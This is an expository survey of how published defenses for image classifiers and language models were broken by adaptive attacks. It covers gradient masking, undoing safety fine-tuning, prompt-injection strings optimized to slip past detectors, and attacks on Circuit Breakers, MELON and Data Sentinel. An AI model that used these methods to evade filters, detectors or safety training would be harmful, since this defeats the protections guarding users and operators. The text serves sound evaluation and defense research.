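After each step, the attack keeps every pixel within a set distance of its original value. If the gradient is zero or misleading, the search fails even though many damaging images exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. It blocks this kind of search without making the classifier more robust.

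In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) traced Sabre's results to gradient masking in the test. The evaluation code used a wrapper designed for defenses that have no usable gradient. The wrapper computes gradients as though the cleaning step left the image unchanged. Sabre's cleaning step already had a good gradient, which the wrapper replaced with a poor approximation. Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust accuracy then fell below 5%, and it fell to 0% when he let the attack take 100 steps instead of seven. It also fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs on which the Sabre paper had reported that attacks succeeded only 11% of the time.

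According to Carlini, Sabre's authors accepted that this correction reduced robust accuracy to 0%. They then released three more versions of the code:

| Release | What went wrong with the gradient | Carlini's change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The wrapper replaced a good gradient with a poor one | Removed the wrapper | 0% robust accuracy |
| Second | A new rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Put a wrapper around the rounding step | 0% on CIFAR-10, 79% on MNIST |
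| Third (May 2024) | Another rounding step had a gradient of zero | Turned rounding off during the search and back on for the test | 0% on CIFAR-10 |
| Fourth (June 2024) | Following the gradient made the classifier more accurate | Put a minus sign in front of the step size | 4% on CIFAR-10 |

The 79% on MNIST is lower than the 87% that an earlier paper got from rounding alone. Carlini trained the model for the second CIFAR-10 result himself with the authors' code, because they had not yet released their own model.

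A plain rerun would have exposed the mismatch between the fourth release and its paper. The code gave 100% accuracy under attack, while the paper reported 93%, so that code can't have produced the published result. Reruns are much less useful for catching a bug that was already in the original experiment. The third release appeared to have 90% robust accuracy, and anyone who ran its evaluation unchanged would have gotten the same figure. The test that gave WildGuard the undisguised request had the same problem, since its code ran without errors but tested the wrong thing.

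### Signs that were visible in the paper

The results in the Sabre paper were enough for Carlini to suspect that something was wrong, even without the code. On a set of speech recordings, the paper reported 83.57% accuracy with no attack and 95.68% under a 20-step attack. Accuracy shouldn't rise under attack, because an attacker can always leave the recordings unchanged. The paper also reported about 93% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by half of its full range. An attacker who can do that can turn every image solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Carlini gave GPT-4 screenshots of the paper and a checklist for evaluating defenses, and it found both problems.

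He quotes a reply from Sabre's authors, which addresses his criticism of the paper and its evaluation but not the later breaks. They object to using a language model to judge research. They attribute the higher accuracy under attack to Sabre filtering noisier inputs more strongly and also removing noise already in the clean recordings. They accept the argument about gray images in theory, but point out that a given attack may not find such images. They say that by "adaptive attacks" they meant choosing the most suitable of several existing attacks for each image, and that they considered designing a new attack against Sabre outside the paper's scope.

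Carlini answers that the paper never stated this narrower meaning, and that people will try to break any published defense. Sabre's result doesn't hold even under the narrower claim, because Carlini's first break used an attack that was already in the paper's evaluation and only gave it the correct gradient.

### Rerunning with a different shuffle

Some results from correct code still depend on an arbitrary choice. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied two defenses against harmful fine-tuning. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal response to harmful questions and answers resembles random noise. TAR does something similar with knowledge that could help someone build weapons, then trains the model further so that the safeguard survives later changes. The paper that introduced TAR, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight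 LLMs*, describes safeguards that attackers can't remove "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". Qi and colleagues also record a claim of resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

Qi and colleagues reproduced the RepNoise results with the released models and code. The original code always presented the training examples in the same order and always picked the model's most likely next token, so every run was identical. Qi and colleagues changed only the order, shuffling the examples differently in each of five runs. At two of the three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

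Qi and colleagues tested TAR with multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, on which guessing gives 25%. The original paper reported that two fine-tuning attacks had failed completely and that a third had raised accuracy to about 45%. These figures were within the range that Qi and colleagues found over five runs per attack. But the highest-scoring run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

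An attacker can repeat the fine-tuning and keep the best result, so the defense's worst run is the one that matters. If 40% of possible orders break a defense, a test with one fixed order has a 60% chance of missing the problem, while a test with five random orders has about an 8% chance. Repeating the test with the original order gives no information about the other orders.

Qi and colleagues also varied other parts of the test:

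| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Replaced the authors' training program with a widely used one from Hugging Face | Attacks on both defenses worked more consistently |
| Increased the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30, then gradually reduced it | The attack on TAR reliably recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Put the test questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers | The first version of TAR scored above 45% without any fine-tuning |
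| Fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples | It largely regained its willingness to answer harmful questions |

When an attacker begins to fine-tune a TAR model, the first gradients are extremely large, and Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting changes damage the model. The slower start defeated TAR because its very small first steps avoid this damage. TAR may therefore have protected the model mainly by making ordinary fine-tuning unstable, a problem that people who train models know how to fix.

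The last two results in the table also cast doubt on whether these defenses remove harmful knowledge. Harmless examples can't teach a model how to answer dangerous questions, so the model must still have had that ability. A second version of TAR was no longer vulnerable to the chat format, but it was overly sensitive to ordinary biology questions.

The TAR paper tested its safeguard against 28 variations of fine-tuning and reported the average in its main table, which made the weak points harder to see. In the biology test, 20 of the 28 used the same method on the same dataset with different settings. Two used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of additional weights, and LoRA largely broke the safeguard. The paper itself reported the LoRA failures, but they barely affected the average.

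Qi and colleagues kept their main tests within the threat models that the two defense teams had set, and they credit both teams with stating those limits. They also acknowledge that such defenses may make attacks harder in some cases. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that fine-tuning can't undo these safeguards, but weaker evidence against the claim that the safeguards stop a single casual attempt.

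### Bugs that many papers share

Two teams that write separate evaluations can still make the same mistake if both use the same attack program. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a new set of testing tools, describes several faults in existing ones.

Attacks such as GCG, which search for a sequence of tokens, may waste effort on sequences that no text can produce. A real attacker usually has to send text, which the service then splits into tokens itself, and the service would merge some neighboring characters into a different token. Older programs tried to filter out these impossible sequences but checked the attack string by itself, so they missed merges where it meets the surrounding text. In 3,000 GCG runs, a new check that includes the surrounding text rejected 2% more candidates, and at least one of these appeared in 94% of the runs.

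This and other corrections to how the programs split and format text raised GCG's success rate by up to 28%, with the same models, requests and attack method. The old programs had made the models look safer than they were, and would also make a defense look more effective than it is.

Another fault arises when a program answers several prompts at once to save time. If the prompts differ in length, some common software gives noticeably different answers than it would give to the same prompts one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of the usual software's answers matched those generated one at a time, compared with 71% for the corrected software. The same code can also give different results on different days because some chat formats automatically insert the date.

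*AdversariaLLM* stands to benefit from faults in competing tools, but its code is public, so other researchers can test its corrections. If several papers report that a defense resists GCG, it's worth checking whether they all used the same implementation before counting them as separate confirmations.

### Matching the check to the error

The errors in these cases call for different work:

| Error | Example | What a plain rerun gives | How to find it |
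|---|---|---|---|
| The code weakens the attack | Sabre's unnecessary wrapper | The same misleading figure | Review the code, or try an attack that doesn't use gradients |
| The result depends on one arbitrary choice | RepNoise's fixed order of examples | The same favorable figure | Repeat the test with several seeds and orders |
| The result depends on one implementation | Faults in shared GCG programs | The same figure if the program is the same | Repeat the test with independently written code |
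| The attack doesn't target the defense's weak point | JBShield's two conditions | A correct figure for the attack tested | Build a new attack |

Code review is difficult without a clue about where to look. Sabre needed a one-line correction, but a reviewer had to know why that line was wrong. Checking how the attack behaves can provide that clue. An attack should not become less successful with more steps, and it should always succeed when it can change the image without limit. If either test fails, the reviewer should look for a fault in the attack before trusting the defense. An attack that uses only the classifier's outputs can also reveal gradient masking, even if the reviewer never finds the bug.

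A varied rerun can be hard to distinguish from a new attack. Qi and colleagues broke TAR consistently by changing only the learning-rate schedule, but they chose that schedule after studying why the original attack had failed. Someone trying settings at random might have taken much longer to find it.

More reruns would probably not have exposed JBShield's weakness. Standard GCG also failed when Derya and Sunar tried it, and suppressing the model's refusals succeeded only 1% to 6% of the time. They found the weakness by studying how the detector makes its decision and directing the search at one of its two scores.

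## How defenses for image classifiers were broken, 2017 to 2020

Two cases, JBShield and Sabre, are too few to show how often published defenses fail once someone else attacks them. Research on image classifiers has a longer record, including 32 defenses that Nicholas Carlini and changing groups of co-authors re-evaluated in three batches between 2017 and 2020.

Like Sabre, these defenses target adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that a classifier mislabels. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the attacker looks for an image *x′* such that

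distance(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε and the classifier's label for *x′* is not *y*

On CIFAR-10, the limit ε usually lets the attacker change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. To find *x′*, the attacker chooses an objective, a number that should rise as the attack gets closer to success, and follows its gradient. The robust accuracy measured with one attack is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on images where this one failed.

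### Ten detectors in 2017

By 2017, several teams had turned to detecting and rejecting adversarial examples instead of trying to label them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but not its parameters or the exact training data.

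Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. Six did much worse than their papers had suggested, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger standard attack. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors, they got past all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One detector relied on a statistical difference between normal and adversarial images of handwritten digits. The difference was real, but it came from the borders, which are almost always blank in normal images and which standard attacks happened to change. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and an attacker could avoid it on the digits.

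The most resistant detector runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and rejects images on which the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first attack tailored to it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They then found that their objective was badly scaled for a gradient search, rewrote it, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the attack had to change images about five times as much as it did without the detector, but the changes were still invisible. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have reported that the detector withstood a tailored attack.

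### One conference in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the defenses in papers accepted that year by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They excluded two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that claimed robustness only to black-box attacks, which left nine. Their attacker knew everything about each defense except the random choices it would make during the test, and changed images only within the limits set in that defense's paper.

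Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. If a defense included a step with no usable gradient, they substituted the gradient of a similar, smoother function. This technique was later misapplied in Sabre's evaluation. For randomized defenses, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

One defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers' strongest attack used a small, fixed set of sizes and paddings and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 32.8%. They had dismissed an attack over a larger set as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues ran one and reduced accuracy to 0%.

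### Thirteen defenses in 2020

Authors responded by testing more of their defenses with adaptive attacks. The share tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. Three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit adaptive attack, but most of the others did.

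With white-box access, Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen. The authors of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply. These five examples are all from CIFAR-10, though the permitted change to an image differs between rows:

| Defense | Accuracy under the authors' attacks | Accuracy after the re-evaluation | Problem with the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Followed gradients that the defense had made useless |
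| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Rounding errors spoiled the gradient |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Stopped after 10 steps |
| Mixup Inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged the results of weak attacks instead of averaging the gradient at each step |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | Optimized the wrong objective |

The Mixup result is a complete break even though 43.9% sounds respectable, because the same model scored 42.5% without the defense.

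### Three recurring errors

Tramèr and colleagues at first expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive. In this defense, a classifier proposes a label, and only the detector for that label can reject the image. The original attack fooled the classifier, then tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels, so it wasted part of its small allowance of pixel changes on detectors that couldn't reject the image. The new attack picked one wrong label, steered the classifier to it, raised that label's detector score, and repeated this for every other wrong label. JBShield's detector later had a similar weakness, since lowering one of its two scores worked much better than lowering both.

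Other attacks leave out part of the defense. One of the thirteen defenses compresses each image and rebuilds it before classification. Its original evaluation used adversarial images made for the classifier alone, and compression repaired them. Tramèr and colleagues ran an existing attack on the compression step and the classifier together. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels per image, compared with 15 for a classifier with no defense.

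Ensemble Diversity, which combines several deliberately different models, lost most of its accuracy when the same attack was run with stronger settings. Tripling the step size lowered its accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of 10 lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times from random starting points lowered it to 7%. Only the last few percentage points required a different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original.

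### Why authors under-attack their own defenses

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that researchers who have worked hard on a defense easily assume it works once the standard attacks fail. At that point they need to try to break it themselves. A bug in the attack gives the same result as a good defense, and since the researchers were hoping for that result, they have little reason to look for a bug. Publication incentives probably make this worse, since a team that breaks its own defense may have nothing left to publish.

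Tramèr and colleagues suggest a more practical cause. Papers that break defenses usually describe only the attack that worked, not the failed attempts or the reasoning that led to it. Later authors reuse an attack designed for someone else's defense and call it adaptive against their own.

Outsiders don't have these motives, but they do need working code. In 2017, no code was available for seven of the ten detectors, even on request. Carlini and colleagues report that for the 2018 study, rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as evaluating their security. By 2020, code for all thirteen defenses was public or available on request.

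### A checklist, a standard attack and a leaderboard

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also contains a checklist, which asks authors to state a threat model, attack the full defense, and release the code and trained model. Many of its items test whether the attack itself is working:

- Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful. If it does, the attack stopped too early.
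- An attack that uses gradients should beat one that doesn't. If it doesn't, the defense may be masking its gradients.
- An adaptive attack should beat one that ignores the defense.
- When the attacker may change the image a great deal, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing, a test that Sabre failed.

A reader can apply some of these tests to a published paper without running any code. However, Carlini and colleagues warn that the tests are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could pass them all, and some of the strongest defenses of the time failed at least one.

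Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow such guidelines could get their evaluations wrong. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two follow the gradients of different objectives and adjust their own step sizes. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

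Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. In 48 cases it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and in the remaining case it came within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers run the evaluation themselves instead of accepting self-reported figures. They also invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and a separate column shows each model's lowest accuracy under any attack so far. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to submit attacks, and too few did.

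In 2021, the top model for CIFAR-10 labeled 92.2% of unaltered images correctly and 66.56% under attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind. It finds that the newest robust models have come closer to ordinary models in accuracy on unaltered images, but a substantial gap remains, especially on harder datasets. AutoAttack is also still in regular use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it to measure its models' robustness.

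### Why the standard attack is only a minimum

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, since a defense that withstands it in part may still fail against another attack. For example, k-Winners-Take-All makes the classifier's output change so abruptly that the gradient at any point is a poor guide to the output a short distance away. AutoAttack left it with 18.5% accuracy, and the third of AutoAttack's four attacks, used alone, failed on every image that the model had classified correctly. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image.

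RobustBench deals with this problem partly by excluding models whose gradients are generally zero, models with random components, and models that run their own optimization for each input, because no standard attack is reliable against them. AutoAttack works well on the models that remain. For the top model in 2021, the best known attack lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points more than AutoAttack did. But the excluded defenses get no ranking, and AutoAttack can't be applied directly to many detectors.

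When a test is fixed, people can also design defenses just to pass it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. They conclude that no automated tool can replace an attack that a person designs for the particular defense.

Tailored attacks are not always stronger, though. For ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version to 32%, while Croce and Hein report 26.3% with AutoAttack. The two teams may have tested different versions of the model, but the comparison is a good reason to run both kinds of attack.

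Automated attacks worked unusually well against image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues point out that in most of computer security, people find the best attacks, with software assisting them. For image classifiers, a short program could search for damaging pixel changes far better than anyone could by hand.

### Did the re-evaluators pick weak defenses?

Researchers broke 10 out of 10, 7 out of 9 and 13 out of 13 defenses. These counts may overstate how often defenses fail in general, because researchers who want to publish a break may choose defenses that look breakable.

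This objection is weakest against the 2018 study, which covered every paper at one conference that met its criteria. Seven in nine is therefore the actual rate for that group. But if those nine papers are treated as a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate is wide, from 40% to 97%. The 2017 study used the earliest papers on detection, so it didn't select for weakness either, though early attempts may be weaker than later ones.

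The objection applies most to the 2020 study. Tramèr and colleagues chose each defense to illustrate a concept, and when they expected several to fail in the same way, they included only one. They say they reported every defense they initially selected, so they didn't hide any that survived. But because they selected for variety, their results don't give a failure rate for the whole field.

AutoAttack's results come from a broader collection of defenses and look less bleak. For 36 of the 49 models, accuracy fell by 10 points or less. Many of these models used variants of adversarial training, the one approach that had already withstood attacks, and a tailored attack might have lowered some of the figures. The collection also leaves out defenses whose authors didn't supply a model or code. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on which defenses one counts and how hard one attacks them.

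The 2020 study's main point, which doesn't depend on a failure rate, is that neither peer review nor a paper's own adaptive attack was enough to show that a defense worked. All thirteen papers had passed peer review at a leading conference, and most reported an adaptive attack on their own defense.

### What held up

Both defenses that survived in 2018 used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. In the version by Madry and colleagues, training looks for the model weights that minimize

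average over training images of [largest error that any permitted change can cause]

Finding the largest error exactly is impractical, so a gradient attack with many steps approximates it. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the paper's claims and measured 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Two years later, AutoAttack lowered that to 44%. The other defense that survived had a claimed accuracy of only 16% under a smaller permitted change, and the re-evaluation found 15%. Its original tests had used a strong attack, and the paper reported the low result.

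At 44% accuracy, an attacker can still make the model mislabel more than half of all images with changes too small to see. The protection also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Madry and colleagues' model labels 87% of them correctly, compared with about 95% for an ordinary model. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but adds that it scales poorly to larger models and doesn't protect against kinds of change that the training left out. Certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof, have also survived, but their proofs usually cover only very small changes.

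Adversarial training needs a strong attack during training. ME-Net and k-Winners-Take-All each combined adversarial training with another defense that made the training attack less effective. Under better attacks, both were less robust than adversarial training alone.

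## Adaptive attacks on language-model defenses

Researchers who attacked image classifiers had a fixed limit on pixel changes, a clear test of success and usually a gradient. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that none of this carries over to language models. Any text may be an attack. Whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of opinion, and people without expertise can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. Text changes by whole tokens, which makes gradients less useful than they are for pixels. Many effective jailbreaks also depend on role-play or a long conversation, which are hard to express mathematically.

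If a defense filters a model's outputs with the same program that later judges them, the filter removes everything the judge would have flagged. The defense then gets a perfect score even if the program misses a great deal of harm. An evaluator therefore needs a judge that the defense doesn't use.

AutoAttack is a reasonable minimum test for image classifiers. Language models have no equally reliable standard attack, so testers usually have to build or adapt one for each defense.

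### How an adaptive evaluation works

The evaluator first defines the threat model. In a prompt injection test, for example, the attacker may control the text of one email but not the user's request. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access: the model's weights and internals, its outputs with their probabilities, or only the final text. The evaluator then installs the defense and checks that it gives roughly the published figure under the original attack.

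The next step is to define what counts as a successful attack, before anyone has seen results. This can be simple for an agent, because the record of its tool calls shows, for example, whether it sent the email the attacker wanted. A jailbreak test needs a judge to decide whether each response counts as a success, so the judge's mistakes affect the measured success rate.

The attack repeats four steps, which Nasr and colleagues call propose, score, select and update. The attacker writes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, keeps the most promising ones, and uses those to decide what to try next.

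Scoring takes the most thought, because a score that records only success or failure gives every early attempt the same zero and leaves the attacker with nothing to improve on. In their search attack, Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model rate each attempt from 1 to 10, and gave the attacker this rating along with the system's output. When the defense was a detector, the attacker also received its confidence score, which an attacker outside the company might not have.

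The main kinds of attack differ in how they improve their candidates:

| Kind of attack | How it improves its candidates | What it needed in this study |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Calculates which token changes would make the wanted output more likely | The weights |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts that model toward the ones that scored well | Outputs, and usually their probabilities |
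| Search | A language model rewrites the best attempts so far, and a program keeps a varied pool of them | Outputs and ratings |
| Human | People write an attack, watch what the system does, and revise | Outputs |

Nasr and colleagues used the gradient attack on only one defense because they consider such attacks unreliable on text. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model received the methods section of the defense's paper. It could revise each attempt over five rounds and had 32 separate sessions per request. The search attack produced eight new candidates at a time and could send up to 800 queries per scenario.

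### What tailoring the attack adds

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses against prompt injection on two small agents, one based on Vicuna-7B and one on Llama 3 8B. In each of 100 scenarios, a tool returned text containing a hidden instruction. Without any defense, the plain instruction worked 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% of the time on the Llama agent. The researchers then used white-box access to add an optimized string of tokens to the instruction, and each defense let through more than half of the attacks.

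To get past a detector, the string has to do two jobs, so the search minimizes a weighted sum:

combined loss = α × attack loss + (1 − α) × detection loss

The attack loss is low when the agent is likely to start using the attacker's tool, and the detection loss is low when the detector is likely to classify the text as harmless. One detector flagged 61% of the plain instructions. After the optimization, it flagged 1% of the attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent.

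Another defense paraphrases incoming text, which disrupts attacks that rely on an exact string of tokens. Zhan and colleagues attacked it with two strings, one that makes the agent obey the attacker and another that makes the paraphrasing model reproduce the first string unchanged.

For two of the defenses, they also measured how much the tailoring itself contributed. They optimized one set of strings against the undefended agent and another against the defended one, then tried both on the defended agent:

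| Defense | Agent | Success with strings built without the defense | Success with strings built against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewrites incoming text | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewrites incoming text | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

A paper based only on the generic attack against the Llama agent could have reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 8% for rewriting. That figure would have been correct and would have come from a real optimization attack, but it would have been a poor guide to what an informed attacker could do.

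These results come from small, old models and an attacker with full access. Zhan and colleagues didn't test combinations of defenses or measure how the defenses affected ordinary tasks. An optimized string is a stronger attack than a plain instruction whether or not there is a defense, so the rise above 9% doesn't show that the defenses make things worse.

### Twelve defenses

The study by Nasr and colleagues is broader and uses larger models. It appeared in October 2025 and was on the USENIX Security 2026 program. The team picked twelve defenses to cover a range of techniques: three that change the prompt, three that train the model, four filters, and two that depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. For each, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It was independent of most of the defenses'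 developers, but one of the filters, Model Armor, is a Google product.

They tested eight of the twelve on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading text that may contain injected instructions. AgentDojo comes with a static attack, a fixed template that claims to be an important message. The search attack used 80 scenarios. All rows but the last are for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

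| Defense | What it does | ASR, static attack | ASR, search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
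| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | A Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions | 2% in its own paper, 5% here | 96% | 73% |

The other four defenses were tested on different benchmarks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO, an optimized safety prompt, and on every request against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both rely on training. The gradient attack succeeded on 96% of requests against RPO. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt and treats the incoming data as safe only if the model can still repeat the key. Its developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

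PIGuard resisted the attacks best of the filters, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some of its resistance may therefore come from blocking harmless text.

Keeping the design of the MELON defense secret would have stopped fewer than one attack in five. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the data. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the second run. Given the paper and the code, it soon found texts that cause no harmful action when the agent is summarizing, and its success rate rose to 95%.

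The static test looks even weaker with GPT-5 Mini, because the fixed template never succeeded, even with no defense. A defense that did nothing would therefore have had a 0% attack success rate. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended GPT-5 Mini. An evaluator should always run the attack without the defense first, and be suspicious of a low success rate if the attack hardly works on the undefended model either.

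GPT-5 Mini is also the main exception to the study's bleak results. The search attack's success rate on it was 75% with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues write that defenses based on prompting gave no improvement over the undefended model, but that describes the other models better than GPT-5 Mini. Over 80 scenarios, the drop from 75% to 47% is probably too large to be chance, although the search ran only once per scenario and its results vary a good deal between runs.

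### How far the twelve results reach

The rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks, goals and attacks differed, and Nasr and colleagues didn't try every attack on every defense. They followed each paper's own procedure where they could, but they implemented some defenses themselves, including Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching on AgentDojo. Reimplementation is a small concern for a defense that only adds a few lines of text, but would be a larger one for a defense with many settings. The reinforcement-learning attack started from a private model with no safety training, so outsiders can't repeat it exactly, but they can try the successful attack texts printed in the paper.

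The twelve-out-of-twelve failure rate also doesn't apply to all published defenses, because Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defenses, including CaMeL, that make the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text can't add an action to a finished plan, so the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These designs suit only some tasks, because an agent often needs to read something before it can decide what to do. But any judgment about whether prompt injection defenses can work should include them, because leaving them out makes defenses look less effective overall than they are.

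The study gives much firmer support to the narrower conclusion that, for most of these defenses, a low attack success rate under static or generic attacks was almost useless for predicting the rate under a tailored one. The gap between the two rates appeared in defenses based on prompting, training, filtering and secrecy.

### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges built from AgentDojo. Participants wrote an injected text, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. They didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so participants had a reason to keep looking for shorter attacks. Software checked the submissions, and human judges ruled on appeals because the software was sometimes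 wrong.

The people and the search attack had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. People also needed fewer queries.

This comparison favors the people, because it counts up to several hundred of them as a single attacker and gives the search one run. The result is closer when each person is compared with the search individually. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. This suggests that a crowd finds attacks that one automated run misses, and that the search is already about as good as a keen individual. The attacks date from 2025, and current models would probably write better ones.

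The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defense in such a contest. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place, compared with 9.3% without it, but PromptGuard is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants resubmitted working attacks in shorter forms, and beginners and experts were not spread evenly over the challenges, so the share depends heavily on who attempted each challenge and how they played.

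The paper reports that participants beat every challenge, yet its appendix gives a success rate of 0.0% for three defended challenges. Rounding could explain this if there were thousands of failed submissions. The competition also had a stricter rule than the main results, since the agent had to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's. A published log of the submissions would resolve the discrepancy.

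### Checking a claimed break

People who report breaking a defense have their own incentives, so their figures need the same scrutiny as the defense's claims. An early attack on Circuit Breakers did work, but the result is less significant than its headline figure suggests.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes a kind of training that makes a model's internal state change sharply when it starts on a harmful answer, which derails the answer. The developers tested this against embedding attacks, among others. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before doing anything else. In an embedding attack, the attacker adjusts those numbers directly, so the input doesn't have to correspond to any real text. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, made three changes to this attack:

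| Version of the attack | ASR, Mistral 7B | ASR, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| With a different update rule and a more sensible starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Also collecting 20 responses per request | 100% | 100% |

The last change, unlike the other two, gives the attacker 20 chances per request. An attacker could reasonably do this, but it means the 100% isn't comparable with the original 9.6%. The comparable figures are 57.2% and 51.7%, which are high enough to refute the original claim.

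Counting the best of 20 responses also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one of 20 harmless responses 64% of the time. Schwinn and Geisler read a sample of 20 outputs and found one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, though other responses to the same request were harmful. They also read 20 outputs that the judge had counted as harmless and found three harmful ones. These small samples suggest that the judge's mistakes do not explain the result.

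Verifiers also need to check the threat model. Only someone with the weights can mount an embedding attack, and Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that it is unrealistically strong for a model behind a commercial service. The same attack also reached 100% success on three models without Circuit Breakers. But the developers had claimed resistance to embedding attacks, so testing that claim was fair. For people who use a model through a website, the later result by Nasr and colleagues matters more, because their attack on Circuit Breakers used ordinary text.

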